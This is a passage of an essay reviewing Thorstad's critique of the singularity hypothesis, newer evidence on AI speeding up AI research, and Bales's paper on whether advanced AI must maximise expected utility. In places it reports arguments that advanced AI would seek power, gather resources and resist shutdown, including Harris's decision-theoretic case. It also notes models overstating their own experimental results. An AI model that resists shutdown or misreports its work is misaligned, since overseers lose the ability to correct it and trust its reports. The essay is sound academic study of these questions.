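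The hypothesis in Thorstad's paper differs slightly from all of these. It is that machines' general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, so his doubts have little bearing on whether AI could automate most work. Sevilla's objection is strongest for Cotton-Barratt's meaning. RobertM's is more relevant to whether AI could overpower us, because it is about machines becoming more capable than people.

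In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview Jacob Haimes recorded in October 2025, Thorstad complained that some people now defend a "weak singularity hypothesis" without accelerating growth or machines far beyond human ability. He considers this a different claim that needs a separate discussion, and objects to presenting it as what advocates meant all along. But he also said that the standard definition allows the growing quantity to be something like intelligence or GDP. An economic singularity with accelerating growth would fit that definition, so Cotton-Barratt and Barnett weren't simply misusing the word.

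Harris's second meaning matters most for existential risk, and it may not require superintelligence. Harris argues this in an undated abstract on the Future of Life Institute's website, accepting that recursive self-improvement has "recently come under scrutiny" but holding that systems of broadly human-level ability would be dangerous enough.

If that is right, it severely limits the suggestion at the end of Harris's GPI summary that doubts about the singularity might naturally lead to doubts about existential risk. Someone could accept everything Thorstad says about growth and remain just as worried. The abstract doesn't contradict Harris's forum comment, since a plausible path to catastrophe needn't be a likely one. But Harris would still have to supply the further argument requested in the comment. This would be demanding, since Thorstad's paper cites growing agreement that even deliberate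 use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Human-level systems would have to do something worse, perhaps through their numbers, speed or control of important institutions.

### Evidence since the debate

In 2024, Harris and the others had little direct evidence on whether AI could speed up AI research. There is now much more. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. On each of eight open-ended research problems, the model planned the experiments and a separate AI agent, the same for every model, wrote the code. The researchers compared 20 models with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. To reach the same score, the experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

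This supports calebp's point about replacing one input with another, because better judgement about experiments can partly make up for limited computing power. Whether the results show acceleration depends on the measure. Measured by computing power saved, the best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by final performance, the trend did not change, with a doubling every 14.6 months.

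The test also left out choosing a research problem, and evidence on more independent research is less favourable to AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain, and they overstated their results.

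*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. According to the essay, agents do make progress where success is easy to verify, but in much of AI research it isn't, so strong benchmark scores may exaggerate how close we are to automating it.

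AI can still speed up research without replacing the researchers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied this at the AI company Anthropic and published its report in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that most of the increase probably came from AI's contribution to research. METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

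This is the kind of evidence RobertM asked about, and it counts against Thorstad's expectation that such obstacles will slow the process. It doesn't yet show the sustained acceleration in his definition, because the pace could double once and then stay constant. Cotra (2026) discusses the same report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. Thorstad and his critics disagree about whether it will.

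According to Mowshowitz, a twofold speed-up is several months ahead of the timeline in "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Thorstad told Haimes that the scenario was written by serious people who could have done better, and that the arguments behind it "really weren't there". He acknowledged that Epoch AI and people at Open Philanthropy had built models that support a singularity, but said his critics more often responded in other ways. He was reluctant to make forecasts, and warned that sceptics damage their own case when they say AI will never do something that it does six months later. The interview took place a year before the METR report, so he could not comment on the report then.

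More measurements of this kind may not settle the matter soon. Thorstad criticised Chalmers for drawing a conclusion about a long process from a single moment in computing history, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds a similar problem with current data. Returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve. The paper recommends tracking how long each round of improvement takes and how much shorter the rounds could become. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, also think the debate rests on shaky data, and favour more experiments. In its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow as well as speed up.

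## The summary of "Will AI avoid exploitation?"

While Thorstad doubts that AI will improve explosively, Bales considers how a highly capable system would behave, however slowly it arrived. The opening lines of the summary of Bales's paper, as given in the Global Priorities Institute's index, express the hope of finding "a straightforward way of predicting the behaviour" of future AI. The summary then introduces the idea that AI will maximise expected utility, because any other system could accept a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. Harris may have written the summary, but this is unconfirmed.

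Bales concludes that this argument fails but can still teach us something about modelling advanced AI. The paper considers systems that are at least roughly comparable to people at creative, scientific, economic, political and military tasks. Bales is far from confident that such systems will exist by 2060, but wants people to think about them early. With nuclear weapons, countries built tens of thousands of warheads before they properly understood nuclear winter.

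### Expected utility

Utility is a number representing how much an agent wants an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

Suppose you think there is an 80% chance of rain and are deciding whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry without one has a utility of 10, getting wet has a utility of 0, and carrying the umbrella has a utility of 6 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, so an expected utility maximiser would take it. If the chance of rain were only 30%, leaving it would have an expected utility of 7, so they would leave it at home.

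Bales is interested in what AI systems do, whatever happens inside them. A system acts as if it were maximising expected utility when its choices match those of some possible maximiser, even if it never calculates expected utility.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices match in this way if and only if its preferences satisfy four rules, or axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
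- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, but not when C is likely enough.

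### The argument from sure losses

The theorem doesn't show that AI systems will satisfy these axioms. Yudkowsky and another AI researcher, Steve Omohundro, inspired an argument that they will, which Bales sets out in three premises:

1. An agent that violates any of the axioms is exploitable, meaning that someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI will not be exploitable.
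3. Knowing that advanced AI acts as if maximising expected utility helps us make useful predictions about it.

If the first two premises are true, advanced AI will act as a maximiser. The argument includes the third premise because a model would be of little use if we could learn nothing about behaviour from it.

Circular preferences are the standard example of an exploitable pattern. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it will pay $1 for each swap it likes. Starting with the apple, it pays $1 for the quince, another for the pear and a third to get the apple back. It now has the same apple and is $3 poorer. Someone could repeat the cycle until the agent ran out of money.

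The conclusion matters for AI safety because many people expect maximisers to be dangerous. They often argue that such systems would seek power and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals, as Thornley (2023) explains in *There are no coherence theorems*. If the argument worked, we could expect this behaviour without knowing how anyone will build the systems. Bales thinks all three premises are false, or at least unsupported.

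### Breaking an axiom without a sure loss

The circular example shows only that one way of violating transitivity is costly. Bales accepts that there are similar arguments for completeness and independence, but says nobody has found one for continuity.

Continuity is different. An agent that violates it might prefer A to B and B to C, but prefer B for certain to any gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. If the agent also prefers A− (A minus a penny) to B, then by transitivity it must prefer A− to any such gamble. It will therefore pay a penny to avoid any risk of C, whether that risk is 10% or one in a billion.

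The penny may have saved the agent from C, so the loss isn't guaranteed, even if the agent's choices look foolish. Bales calls such an agent quasi-exploitable and doubts that advanced AI must avoid this. A system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed price to reduce any chance of it.

It also isn't clear that anyone could easily profit from such a system. If a swindler promised it infinite value in return for £100, the promise might be a lie, and the system could probably find a better way to pursue infinite value with the same money.

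Thornley describes a different agent, one that violates completeness because it can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. The agent isn't indifferent between them. If someone added a dollar to the egg, an indifferent agent would choose the egg, but this agent still couldn't decide.

Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It might swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they cost it a dollar. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

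This agent avoids the loss without being a maximiser. If a utility function described its preferences, the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with the dollar, because the agent has no preference between the album and either of them. But the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, so those two can't have equal utility.

Thornley shows that the rule never requires such an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. An agent that doesn't know which trades are coming may still lose out, but its ignorance could be to blame rather than its preferences.

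Bales is less convinced, and suspects that the trading argument for completeness does work when the aim is to model behaviour. This disagreement also affects the other three axioms because, according to Thornley, the most careful trading arguments for them, in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, all assume completeness.

### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

The case for the second premise is that developers will work hard to make AI competent, and exploitable systems are less competent. Companies will keep and improve the best systems and drop the others, and AI will help with this work. Bales agrees that this will probably make AI less exploitable, but doubts that it will remove every exploitable preference.

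Successful organisations can be exploitable too. Suppose a three-person company board decides by majority vote, and its members rank three plans as follows:

| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Alice and Carol prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences are transitive, but the board as a whole prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards still vote this way in very competitive markets, so either the weakness does them little harm or voting has benefits that outweigh it. Bales admits that comparisons like this are only suggestive.

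Being immune to such trades may also be less valuable than it sounds. To exploit an AI system's preferences, someone must know what they are, want to take advantage of them, and be able to offer the right trades. A system with perfectly consistent preferences would still be vulnerable to fraud, threats and people with better information. Developers might protect a system more by teaching it about financial markets than by removing every inconsistency from its preferences.

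The immunity also takes computing power. Finding the option with the highest expected utility becomes impractical when a system distinguishes too many possible situations. For instance, thirty yes-or-no facts about the world allow more than a billion combinations. A system can simplify its picture of the world or use approximations, but then it may miss something important or only roughly match a maximiser.

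An AI system might have reason to leave the inconsistency in place when it designs its successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to remove one of these preferences, and might replace the last with a preference for A over C. The successor would then pay to replace C with A, which the original system considers a change for the worse. This reasoning applies only if the original system cares about outcomes regardless of who brings them about.

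Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. That judgement is plausible but could change as AI develops. Bales mentions that an opponent with access to a system's source code might find weaknesses more easily, and that with enough effort, developers might not have to choose between consistency and other improvements. These points matter more when AI systems bargain with each other often.

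### Would the conclusion be useful?

Even if advanced AI acted as if it were maximising expected utility, we could not predict anything about what it would do from that alone, because we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility if we are free to choose the utilities.

Bales gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent seems exploitable, but it may have wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it got what it wanted. More simply, we could assign positive utility to every action the agent takes and zero to everything else.

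This creates a dilemma for the whole argument. If we describe outcomes simply, as fruit and money, the agent has lost three pennies, but then an AI system that cares about timing or its own actions may not fit the model. If we describe them in enough detail, every agent fits the model, but none is clearly exploitable. To predict how AI systems will behave, we need independent evidence about what they will care about.

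Bales suggests looking for this evidence in current AI techniques, if future systems are likely to descend from them. We might also expect advanced AI to have fairly simple goals, perhaps because they are easier to compute. One such goal would be to win as many chess games as possible, with no limit on when or where. A system with this goal would have reason to survive and gather resources, since both would help it win more games. This would be an important prediction, but it follows mostly from the assumption that the goal has no limits.

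### Training and competition

People who worry about AI could accept all these criticisms and reply that they are concerned about agents that care only about the state of the world and not about how they achieve it, even if those agents aren't exactly consistent. In *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, the author imagines Yudkowsky replying this way. Such agents may be easier to train and more competitive than agents with built-in restraints, and they may become more common once AI systems do the research.

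This is a serious reply because it doesn't depend on the axioms. The way training works also gives it some support, since results are often easier to check than conduct. For example, a company can measure a trading system's profit every day but may wait much longer for a court to decide whether its trades were legal.

The essay's author still thinks restrained agents are feasible. Developers could first train an unrestrained agent, then train a second to imitate it except where the first breaks the rules. This might roughly double the cost because it takes two training runs, and it wouldn't help if the first agent were already too dangerous to train. Companies also have commercial reasons to want restraint, because an unrestrained agent could destroy their data or break the law on their behalf. A narrow focus needn't make a system weak, since chess programs that consider only legal moves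 play far better than any human.

Under this reply, the worry may therefore still be justified, but a proof about preferences can't settle whether it is. That depends on the costs of training, what companies choose to deploy and how well society supervises them.

Bales's revised, more modest argument is that pressure to avoid losses may push AI closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that it often encounters and where exploitation is a real threat. Bales recommends using the expected utility model alongside others, such as game theory for interactions between people, institutions and AI systems, and looser ideas about goal-directed behaviour. Sometimes it may be more useful to find out what goals a system is likely to develop than to refine the mathematics of its choices.

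### Reception

The paper has received little public reaction, and no reaction to the summary is known. GPI's forum post of the paper's introduction drew no comments. An editor of a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety shared the abstract on LessWrong, a discussion site where people had often debated the argument.

One reader there wished that Bales had considered a weaker version of the second premise. If we can't find a way to exploit an AI system, it may be useful to treat it as a maximiser, even if it is in fact complicated and flawed. A poor chess player, for instance, may have no better way to predict a stronger one than to expect good moves. The reader conceded that the argument is a little circular, since we have to know what the system is trying to achieve before we can say that nobody has exploited it. Unlike in chess, we may not know an advanced AI's aim in advance.

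In the abstract on the Future of Life Institute's website, Harris also uses decision theory to argue that useful AI systems will resist shutdown. Like the argument that Bales rejects, this one relies on a formal condition that useful systems are supposed to meet, in this case Thornley's principle of time-step dominance.
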